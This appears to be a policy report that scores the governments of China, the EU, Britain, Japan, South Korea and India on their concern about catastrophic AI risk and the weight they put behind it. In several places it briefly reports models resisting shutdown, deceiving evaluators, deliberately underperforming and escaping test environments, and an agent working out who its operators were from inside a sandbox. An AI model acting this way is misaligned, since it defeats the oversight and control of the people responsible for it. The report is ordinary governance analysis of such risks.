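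No Chinese rule in force requires developers to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before releasing it domestically, a gap SemiAnalysis also found. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece, obscures this gap by citing the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework as requiring tests for extreme risks before release. The laboratory can require such tests only for its own models, not for those of other developers such as Alibaba.

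More rules may be coming, as the state planning commission said in early November that it was speeding up safety standards and ethical guidelines for developers. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports this and describes companies acting before the ban was final: Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model, Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship. These decisions don't count toward the government's score, but they suggest that developers take a draft from two ministries seriously.

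### Publications in a one-party state

Chinese ministries settle most of their disagreements before they publish, so outsiders see the agreed wording and little of the argument behind it. American politics produces a lot of evidence as a by-product, because cabinet members contradict each other, companies lobby in public, and legislators question officials on the record. This difference affects the scoring sheet in several ways.

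The Politburo's 2025 list of monitoring, warnings and emergency response appears, with slight changes, in Xi's 2026 speech and again in Framework 3.0. When lower bodies copy their leaders' wording, scorers learn about one position that many offices have endorsed. By the reasoning in the earlier Bayes' rule example, ten such statements should change an analyst's assessment little more than the first does.

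A change in official Chinese wording can be more informative than a remark by an American cabinet member, because Chinese officials choose the wording carefully and others have to follow it. This makes it especially useful to compare drafts with final versions. The final version of the 2023 rules on generative AI was less restrictive than the draft and gave development equal weight with *anquan* (safety or security). TC260 also weakened its standard for generative AI when it dropped an early draft's warning about biological weapons. The two changes suggest that officials were reducing demands on developers while warnings in non-binding documents grew longer.

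The sheet probably scores China too high on persistence (S3). A warning loses its points if someone of equal rank contradicts it, and no other Chinese official has Xi's rank. China's score for costs (B3) is probably too low, because that line awards 2 points for a duty that domestic companies publicly opposed, and a Chinese company has good reason to keep its opposition private.

Scientists' statements are also harder to classify. University presidents in China are generally Party officials, and academics often carry ideas to the leadership, so a professor's speech isn't simply a private opinion. The Party tolerated Yao's remarks about elimination, so the subject is permitted, but the leadership may not agree with him.

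### Sincere concern or useful language

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American non-profit that expects superintelligence to be disastrous. In an April 2026 memo, MIRI argues that China has consistently been willing to work with others on governing AI. The evidence includes the remarks by Ding and Li, the agreement between Xi and Biden on nuclear weapons, China's signature at Bletchley and the warnings of Yao and Zeng. China's clearest official statement came in July 2023, when its UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to stop it at critical moments.

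The memo has weaknesses as evidence. It includes only favourable statements, and about half of its entries come from scientists, a scholar or a magazine. Zhang's remarks predate the period scored here. A government may also be willing to negotiate for many reasons other than fear. But Xi's speech and Framework 3.0 both came after the memo and strengthen its case.

Sceptics can offer three other explanations for the same language. One is political control. A party that wants technology to obey it will call for "controllable" AI whatever it thinks about the risk of human extinction, and the rules it enforces are about content. OhmyNews argues that for China the risk is technology slipping out of the order of state and society. Political control explains the breadth of the framework well, but it is less able to explain why TC260 would describe models that disable shutdown scripts or deliberately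 perform badly, since a censor has little use for such descriptions.

Diplomacy is another explanation. TC260 released Framework 3.0 eleven days before the United States and China announced their AI dialogue, and Guo promoted the UN as the main forum in a statement the next day. Singer and colleagues had already suspected that China backed its safety association to gain a seat in international discussions. Yet the framework has a full Chinese text with separate guidance for people who develop, deploy, operate and use AI, which would be a lot of work for a document meant only to impress foreigners.

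The last explanation is that China is behind in AI. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year consistently showed Chinese models lagging American ones. A country that is behind gains if fear slows the leader. But a government that only wanted to slow others would have no reason to draft limits on its own companies' exports.

The export draft is therefore the most interesting test of China's sincerity, and it offers evidence for both sides. The commerce ministry said that the curbs would prevent misuse and "ensure that AI remains under human control" (The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026)). They would also require a sacrifice, because Chinese companies have won users and trust abroad by giving their models away. However, ChinaTalk describes the export list as a toolbox of technologies that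 give China leverage over other countries, and the same draft covers solar panels and gene therapies. A model that can copy itself would be as dangerous in China as abroad, so a government that mainly feared loss of control would restrict it at home too.

On balance, the technical officials who write the frameworks appear to understand the danger and take it seriously. Xi has endorsed their central concern in general terms. But this has not yet led the government to place any burden on domestic developers that couldn't be explained by an interest in control, diplomacy or competition.

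### The scores for China

These scores cover the central government as of early December 2026.

| Line | Low | High | Reason for the low value | Reason for the high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1: gravest harm named | 3 | 3 | Framework 3.0 describes models that resist shutdown and deceive evaluators | Xi's speech also concerns systems beyond human control |
| S2: authority | 1 | 3 | TC260 is a standards committee | Xi leads the ruling party |
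| S3: persistence | 1 | 3 | Xi's clear warning dates only from July 2026 | The frameworks named loss of control in 2024, 2025 and 2026 |
| B1: duties on developers | 1 | 2 | The frameworks and the industry commitments are voluntary | Exporters must register models that can copy themselves or escape test environments |
| B2: public capacity | 1 | 2 | The safety association had no visible budget and doesn't test models | State-backed bodies such as CAICT test models |
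| B3: cost accepted | 0 | 1 | Other motives could explain the spending and the export rules | State money pays for research and tests on catastrophic risks |

The low values for authority (S2) and persistence (S3) can't both apply, because they depend on different statements. A scorer who relies on TC260 gives 3 for gravity, 1 for authority and 3 for persistence, since the three editions of its framework, published from 9 September 2024 to 14 September 2026, just meet the two-year requirement. A scorer who relies on Xi alone gives 3, 3 and 1. Both total 7. If the frameworks count as earlier statements of the warning that Xi repeated, the total is 9, so stated concern ranges from 7 to 9 out of 9. Backing ranges from 2 to 5.

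China scores high on B2 because some of its work is at least partly about loss of control. Elmgren and Guest report that CAICT's testing platform seems to check whether a model asks for rights of its own, and that a CAICT paper discusses humans losing control. The score is below 3 because CAICT anonymises most of the results it reports.

If content rules counted, China's B1 score would rise to 3, because the regulator has clearly applied them to named developers. Providers must register their public generative AI services, and the regulator publishes the names of those it has accepted. But the score would then measure how firmly China controls what models output to the public, and a reader could mistake China's rules for the strictest against catastrophic risk.

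If China adopted the export ban, B1's high value would stay at 2 until a ministry applied the ban to a named company. B3 could rise if ministries used the ban to block a valuable sale and published a reason specific to the model's dangerous abilities. A rule requiring the same model to pass safety tests before its release in China would be stronger evidence, because wanting to keep technology from foreigners couldn't explain it.

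## Assessing the European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union, unlike China, has a law that makes developers assess their most advanced models for catastrophic risk, but it has little experience of testing those models itself. Britain has an experienced testing institute but no law on frontier AI.

### What the AI Act asks of frontier developers

The AI Act of 2024 regulates general-purpose models separately from the products that use them. Every provider of such a model must document it for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used to train it.

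Heavier duties apply only to models with "systemic risk". The 2024 version of the Act presumed that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations posed such a risk. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the American FRONTIER bill. Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to defeat their safeguards. They must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the hardware it runs on.

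The Act defines systemic risk broadly, as large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Its preamble mentions more specific concerns, including chemical and biological weapons, models that copy themselves, and "unintended issues of control", a phrase from the Bletchley Declaration. However, a preamble creates no duties, and this one attributes the concerns to "international approaches".

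The Commission has been plainer, naming loss of control among the large-scale harms that providers of the most advanced models must address, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission's list also includes cyberattacks, manipulation, violations of basic rights, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear incidents.

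The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how companies can comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and again lists loss of control as one such risk. By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act, but has to show that it complies in another way.

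This code is separate from a newer one on labelling AI-generated content, which more than 180 organisations have signed, according to Help Net Security. The newer code covers deception and deepfakes, so its much longer list of signatories is not evidence of concern about catastrophe.

### What the Commission has enforced

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists the new powers, which include evaluating models, restricting access to them, and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

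The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, first used its powers that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests for information. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

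It is less clear how much pressure the requests put on companies. Mondaq calls them legally binding and dates them 29 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them 24 August and notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, for AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request but risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. For models, a request has to mention the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the answers aren't good enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model.

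The Commission's tone hardened in September, after agents had escaped their test environments. A spokesperson said it was high time that providers got their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a German article based on reporting by Heise. By November the Commission had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

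The table shows how far enforcement had gone by early December 2026.

| Rules | Date they apply | Known enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Safety duties for models with systemic risk | August 2025; Commission powers from August 2026 | Requests for information, then more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Training summaries and copyright | August 2025; Commission powers from August 2026 | Requests to more than 30 companies |
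| AI systems that make sexual images without consent, or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 | A ban, with a complaint tool, on its first days |
| Most high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | None possible yet |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 | None possible yet |

There is no sign that the Commission has fined a frontier developer under the Act, compelled a model evaluation or ordered a model off the market. Uuk describes an open letter in which three European non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with those steps. The signatories also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

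The Commission does fine American technology companies under other laws. In July it fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, etailment reports. But that is a competition law, and it is easier to prove that a company favoured its own services than that it underestimated the chance of losing control of a model.

### The Omnibus and the product-safety objection

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules on high-risk systems to the dates in the table. High-risk systems are mostly ordinary uses of AI with serious consequences for individuals, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. The package also added the ban on sexual images, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

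The Omnibus delays rules on individual rights and product safety but leaves the duties on frontier models in force, so scoring it as a retreat from concern about catastrophe would be a mistake. The new ban on fake nudes doesn't show a retreat either, because the EU has also named graver harms.

A common objection to scoring the EU highly is that European AI law is mainly about safe products and fundamental rights. The package supports this objection, which is true of most of the Act. Even among the August requests, those about copyright and training data went to more companies than could plausibly have received questions about dangerous capabilities. Scoring the EU by the Act's length or number of rules would be the same mistake as counting China's content rules.

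But the systemic-risk duties plainly deal at least in part with the gravest harm, which is the sheet's criterion. The follow-up questions are also good evidence of motive, because a regulator interested only in consumer protection would have little reason to ask whether models are getting harder to monitor.

### Brussels, Paris and Berlin

Virkkunen has made the Commission's clearest recent statements. When enforcement began, she said the most advanced models "create risks on an entirely new scale", and by November she was warning that incidents like the attack on Hugging Face would probably happen again. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has been vaguer. Uuk relays a Financial Times report that she said working with the new US Congress offered a chance to discuss global AI governance. She named no harm, so the statement scores nothing for gravity. She quoted the open letter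 on the risk of extinction from AI in September 2023, but that was two months before the scoring period begins.

France and Germany have talked more about the burden of regulation. Both joined the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023. Later that month, they and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models regulate themselves through codes of conduct, part of the campaign for weaker requirements that Chatham House describes. In December, President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe was about to regulate things it would no longer produce or invent. At a summit in Berlin in November 2025, the French and German governments called for a 12-month delay to the high-risk rules, and the Omnibus later gave companies a longer one.

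None of these statements denies that AI is dangerous, and the Berlin request did not seek to change the frontier duties. France and Germany also show signs of interest in AI security. In April 2026 the British minister Liz Kendall named both countries among the "middle powers" that Britain would work with on it, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Her remark can't count toward either country's score, however, because she was speaking for Britain.

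Scoring the EU as one power makes sense because the AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models. France and Germany can't enforce the systemic-risk duties or excuse a company from them, so separate scores would credit each government with a law that it tried to weaken and doesn't administer. However, a single score hides their attempts to weaken it. Member states also remain responsible for national security, so a ranking that covered military AI would have to score France and Germany separately.

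### The scores for the European Union

| Line | Low | High | Reason for the low value | Reason for the high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1: gravest harm named | 3 | 3 | The Commission lists loss of control among the harms providers must address | The Act's preamble also mentions models that copy themselves |
| S2: authority | 2 | 3 | The preamble relays other people's concerns, and a Commission announcement ranks with a ministry's | The Act is a law |
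| S3: persistence | 2 | 3 | The code that the Commission approved (2025) and its own announcement (2026) fall in two separate years | Counting the Act of 2024, the warning spans more than two years |
| B1: duties on developers | 2 | 3 | So far the Commission has only asked questions | It has used the Act to question OpenAI and Anthropic |
| B2: public capacity | 1 | 2 | The AI Office is still building its test environments, and a scorer may not find a budget of its own within the Commission's | A scorer who finds that budget can count it as a funded body |
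| B3: cost accepted | 1 | 2 | The Commission spends money on testing, but the duties fall mainly on foreign companies | European companies publicly opposed the duties |

The EU's stated concern totals 9 if the AI Act counts as a warning, or 7 if only the European Commission's own statements count. Its backing ranges from 4 to 7.

The B1 value is high only if a demand for information counts as enforcement. The sheet supports this reading because its only criterion is whether a regulator has applied the law to a named developer. A stricter scorer could withhold the high value until the AI Office evaluates a model or orders a company to change something.

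On B2, the EU has more authority than capacity. etailment reports that the Commission wants its own secure environments so that it doesn't have to rely on what providers tell it, and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about these environments. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also co-leads the World Internet Conference report, so any praise in that report for the EU's arrangements would not be fully independent.

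The best evidence for a 2 on B3 is an open letter of July 2025, in which the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, ASML and Airbus, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The Commission refused at the time. It later gave way on high-risk systems but kept the duties on models. Few of the signatories build frontier models, though, so most of them were objecting to duties that would fall on other companies.

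The EU also gets some new models late or not at all, but this doesn't earn it a 3 because the companies made those decisions themselves. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU and 7% in Britain. Britain has no frontier AI law, so the Act can't easily explain most of the EU delays. Data protection or commercial priorities may matter more.

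### British language since Bletchley

Britain's official interest in AI risk began with Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, who met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street in 2023. He recalled them saying that AI's abilities were accelerating. He announced a new institute at the Bletchley summit that November, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Days before the summit, he warned that in extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. Like von der Leyen's remark, that warning falls just outside the scoring period, but the Bletchley text raises similar concerns in milder words.

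The Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept the AI Safety Institute, and in February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. As with the American centre, the new name did not signal less concern about AI risk. Kyle called the loss of control over advanced AI catastrophic that same month.

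For the next year ministers sounded calmer and mostly discussed hackers. When the institute published its first report on trends in frontier AI, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said it put "evidence, not speculation" at the centre of policy and would help Britain benefit from AI, according to the government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In an open letter to business leaders in April 2026, Kendall warned that models were becoming able to find and exploit software weaknesses very quickly. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* reports that she based the warning on the institute's tests of Anthropic's Mythos.

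The summer's incidents led the UK government to raise loss of control again. On 12 October Narayan promised to change a cybersecurity bill to protect organisations against loss of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. He also told developers not to release a system if they couldn't adequately control its risks.

Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, went much further when he gave evidence to a committee of MPs on 30 November. He said the world was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction, and that people must always keep control of it. His office's statement, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, sets out four principles for a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 will agree under Britain's presidency in 2027:

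- People can tell when AI is going wrong, and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham drew on a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had written to him the day before, which Downing Street published. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes its conclusion that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The institute added that it remained highly uncertain, and it found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* reports that the institute also warned that signs of AI improving itself might appear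 only after the process had begun.

There are reasons to be cautious about how much this reveals. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) quotes the Financial Times' view that AI seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham when he took office. He gave the speech days after a cyberattack, probably assisted by AI, disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions. A government about to chair the G20 also gains influence by making its subject sound urgent. But publishing the letter makes Burnham's warning more credible and harder for him to drop quietly.

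### The AI Security Institute

The institute calls itself the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security research. In 2025 Singer and colleagues put its full-time staff at more than 100 and its budget at about £50 million a year. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press story, says the American centre, CAISI, receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies a British figure of about $80 million. The $10 million figure supports the higher of the two American scores for public capacity, since it suggests that CAISI has its own budget.

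Downing Street's statement also mentions £500 million from the latest Budget. The money covers frontier AI testing, cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, so it is not all for the institute.

The AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together the first two years of results. The institute also publishes work on individual models. In its cyber tests of Claude Mythos Preview, it found further improvement on standard hacking puzzles and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Kendall quoted its judgment that Mythos was substantially better at attacking computer systems than any model it had tested before.

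Other work is closer to loss of control. In one experiment, the AI Security Institute put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of its operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research. The institute has also studied "cheating", where a model goes outside its task or breaks the rules. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) summarises the finding that more capable models might cheat in ways that are more damaging and harder to detect. The Alignment Project, a grant programme, has raised £27 million, partly from outside partners, and supports 60 research projects.

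### Testing by consent

The institute has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to Reuters, but it can't require a company to share a closed model. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

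The companies' consent is not always enough to secure access. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing frontier models. In October Narayan announced that testing had resumed, with models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In August he had called early access "really, really unique" and said only the United States shared it, according to ITPro's *Reports*. The US block deprived Britain of much of its main strength in AI safety for a time, and British law offered no remedy.

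This objection is a good reason not to treat the institute as a regulator, but its work is still some evidence of concern. Britain spends more on testing than the much richer United States, and it publishes findings that its ministers have to answer for. Voluntary access may also lead companies to share more, since the institute can't fine them. The Commission may find companies less open when its own test environments are ready.

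### Still no frontier AI law

The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation. In its reply of 20 November, the government stressed the role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Burnham then told MPs that common international principles should come first, and he gave no timetable for a bill.

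The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a report two days before that reply. It identified ten gaps, including the lack of any power to obtain models, require incident reports or halt a deployment. The committee wants a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Its warnings don't represent the government's position, and neither does the private member's bill to ban superintelligence that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced in September without government support.

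The UK's closest equivalent to a frontier AI law is a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government tabled it on 19 October, and detailed rules would follow in secondary legislation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith, who opposes the clause, believes it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models, if an energy company or data centre relied on those models. Miller, by contrast, considers it too weak in *Cyber security*. He describes it as a power to gather information after an incident caused by "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, while reporting of near misses would be voluntary. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

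Before the government introduced the clause, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained that the government's plans placed no obligation on AI developers. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that she suspected any duty to report incidents might fall only on the operators of essential services. The bill had not become law by early December.

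### The scores for the United Kingdom

| Line | Low | High | Reason for the low value | Reason for the high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1: gravest harm named | 3 | 3 | Ministers have warned of loss of control | Burnham warned that AI could improve itself beyond human control |
| S2: authority | 2 | 3 | The earlier warnings under Labour came from ministers | Burnham is the head of government |
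| S3: persistence | 1 | 3 | Burnham's own warning dates only from November 2026 | British governments have named the danger since 2023, and none has withdrawn it |
| B1: duties on developers | 1 | 1 | Companies agree voluntarily to testing | The cyber bill is not yet law |
| B2: public capacity | 2 | 3 | Access depends on companies and on Washington, which blocked it for a time | The institute tests models before release and publishes results |
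| B3: cost accepted | 1 | 1 | The government spends money on tests and research that cover loss of control | It has imposed no duty that British firms opposed, and has delayed no model |

Burnham's warning alone scores 3 for gravity, 3 for authority and 1 for persistence, a total of 7. The ministers' warnings, from the Seoul statement of 2024 to Narayan's speech, score 3, 2 and 3 on the same measures, a total of 8. If Burnham's warning counts as a continuation of theirs, the total is 9. The UK's stated concern therefore ranges from 7 to 9, the same range as China's and the EU's. Its backing ranges from 4 to 5.

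British spending qualifies for the point on B3 more clearly than American spending does. The Commons committee hopes that Britain can export AI testing services, so commerce could explain part of the spending, but it does not explain well the grants for research on keeping AI under control. Anthropic announced a six-week delay to the next stage of its latest model on the day Burnham spoke, but Britain gets no credit for this because the company made the decision.

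If Parliament passes the cyber bill, scorers will need to read the secondary legislation before changing B1. The score would rise to 2 if that legislation required OpenAI or Google DeepMind to test models or report loss of control, but not if it only required a water company to report that an AI agent had attacked it, in which case the score would stay at 1.

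## Assessing Japan, South Korea, India and other powers

Unlike Britain, Japan and South Korea have each passed a national law on AI. But Japan's law contains no fines, and South Korea has mostly suspended its fines until at least January 2027.

### Japan's promotion law

Japan's parliament passed its AI law on 28 May 2025. A summary by the law firm White & Case, *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*, says the act promotes AI, sets out basic principles and imposes no monetary penalties. The government can investigate companies and advise them. It can also name those that break the rules if it thinks this is necessary, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*. But Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026) reports that companies can decide whether to answer an investigation, and that some have not cooperated.

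Japan's government became more worried in 2026. It revised its first AI plan after only six months, with Anthropic's Mythos and AI-assisted cyberattacks in mind, according to Adnkronos' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026). The new version, the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), still aims to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world", but it also warns of agents that find weaknesses in computer systems and attack them on their own, and of large-scale failures when one malfunction sets off another. Its section on governance doesn't mention losing control of AI.

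*AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes binding safety duties that a Japanese government working group proposed in November. A strategy panel outlined a bill on the 27th. Infobae reports that the duties would apply only to high-performance services that could cause widespread harm, including foreign services with enough users in Japan. Providers would have to block answers that help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive threats, and report serious harm to the government.

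Under the bill, officials would first recommend a correction and then order it. They could punish only a company that ignored the order or a demand for information. Nikkei reported fines of up to ¥100 million (about $627,000), a small sum for OpenAI or Google, but the official outline gives no figure. The bill should reach parliament in 2027, so it doesn't count toward the ranking yet.

### Takaichi's warning and the Hiroshima Process

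Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi joined a French-hosted meeting online on 9 November. In a post reprinted in ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026), she called loss of control of AI a new security challenge, alongside its misuse for cyberattacks. But Japan did not sign the meeting's joint declaration, the Paris Call. Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara said the government was still considering its response and shouldn't prejudge any particular approach. The Japanese developer Sakana AI did sign, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

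The Hiroshima Process gives Japan a longer record of stated concern about AI risk. Its voluntary code of conduct calls for developers to assess whether their models could help people make weapons or could copy themselves. G7 leaders endorsed the framework containing the code in December 2023, so it expresses the other G7 governments' concern as much as Japan's.

Japan plans to expand its AI Safety Institute, founded in 2024, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025). The July plan assigns the institute to evaluate frontier models for threats to national security. Under present law, it still needs companies' consent, as Britain's institute does.

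| Line | Low | High | Reason for the low value | Reason for the high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1: gravest harm named | 3 | 3 | Takaichi named loss of control | The Hiroshima code also covers models that copy themselves |
| S2: authority | 2 | 3 | Japan's warning at Seoul came from a minister | Takaichi is the head of government |
| S3: persistence | 1 | 3 | Takaichi's own warning dates only from November 2026 | G7 leaders, including Japan's, endorsed a similar warning in 2023 |
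| B1: duties on developers | 1 | 1 | The Hiroshima code is voluntary | The bill with penalties is still an outline |
| B2: public capacity | 1 | 2 | A scorer may not find a separate budget for the institute | A scorer who finds one can count it as a funded body |
| B3: cost accepted | 0 | 1 | A wish to make AI products trusted could explain the spending | The institute's work on threats to national security is money spent on AI risk |

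Takaichi's warning alone scores 3, 3 and 1, for a total of 7. If the G7 text counts as an earlier statement of the same warning, the total rises to 9. Japan's backing ranges from 2 to 4, the same as the United States'.

### South Korea's law and its grace period

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that Article 32 requires safety measures for high-performance systems, while separate articles cover "high-impact" uses. A single system can fall under both. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* reports that the science ministry's draft notice set a general threshold of 10^26 computing operations for the safety duties and added risk-based criteria. The American FRONTIER bill uses the same threshold. Developers of systems above it must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout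 a system's life, manage incidents and report their results to the ministry.

The penalties are small. Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation* puts the maximum fine at 30 million won, about $22,000. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), the grounds for a fine include disobeying a corrective order, refusing an inspection and failing to appoint a representative in South Korea.

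The ministry also promised a grace period of at least a year. Officials are generally postponing investigations and fines during this period, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life, according to the US International Trade Administration. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes the ministry describing the effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

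South Korea's duties on AI developers are in force despite the grace period on fines. Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the ministry had rejected calls to suspend them. South Korea therefore scores 2 for duties on developers (B1). The grace period prevents a 3, but scorers should reassess this once the ministry can impose fines.

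### Catching up and staying safe

South Korean officials talk mostly about the AI race. On 28 November 2026 President Lee Jae Myung called it "a silent war at the national level", according to Qazinform's *South Korea's Lee pledges all-out efforts to lead AI race*. In September, when American executives were asking for a slower pace, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, replied that slowing down means something different for a country still catching up. Neither man denied in these remarks that AI is dangerous, and The Korea Times' *Korea cannot afford to slow down AI development* (2026) also reports that Bae wanted safety work to advance in step with the technology.

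Lee gave his gravest warning in September 2025, when he chaired a UN Security Council debate on AI. He compared AI to a tiger cub that might grow up to devour people, an image he credited to the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Ministers at the 2024 Seoul summit had described the risks more precisely.

OhmyNews reported in November 2026 that a South Korean national task force on superintelligence is to propose ten additions to the country's AI action plan by June 2027. "Superintelligence" probably has its usual meaning here, since the science ministry had said in October that it had no plans to copy Washington's use of "super intelligence" for all AI, according to The Korea Times' *Korea has no plans to follow US push to replace term AI* (2026). But the task force could be seeking protection from superintelligence or profit from it, so its name does not count toward South Korea's ranking.

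| Line | Low | High | Reason for the low value | Reason for the high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1: gravest harm named | 3 | 3 | The Seoul ministers described models that evade human oversight | Lee's tiger cub might devour people |
| S2: authority | 2 | 3 | The Seoul text came from ministers | Lee is the head of state |
| S3: persistence | 1 | 2 | Lee's own warning dates from a single year | South Korea joined warnings about control in 2023 and 2024 |
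| B1: duties on developers | 2 | 2 | The safety duties are in law | The ministry has deferred enforcement |
| B2: public capacity | 1 | 2 | A scorer may not find a separate budget for the safety institute | A scorer who finds one can count it as a funded body |
| B3: cost accepted | 0 | 2 | A wish to sell trusted products could explain the spending | Korean companies may have publicly opposed the safety duties |

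The 2 for B3 needs checking. Yoo lists safety duties among the main subjects of the comments on the draft decree, but a scorer would have to find a Korean company that criticized those duties in particular. South Korea's stated concern ranges from 7 to 8. Ministers' statements alone score 3, 2 and 2, and Lee's alone score 3, 3 and 1, so each set totals 7, while taking the higher score on each item gives 8. The country's backing ranges from 3 to 6.

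### India's guidelines and summit

India's electronics and IT ministry published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. They recommend voluntary measures and the use of existing laws, and conclude that a separate AI law is not needed for now. One of their seven principles is "innovation over restraint". They mention loss of control only in a list of risks that also includes deepfakes, discrimination and disruption of the AI supply chain.

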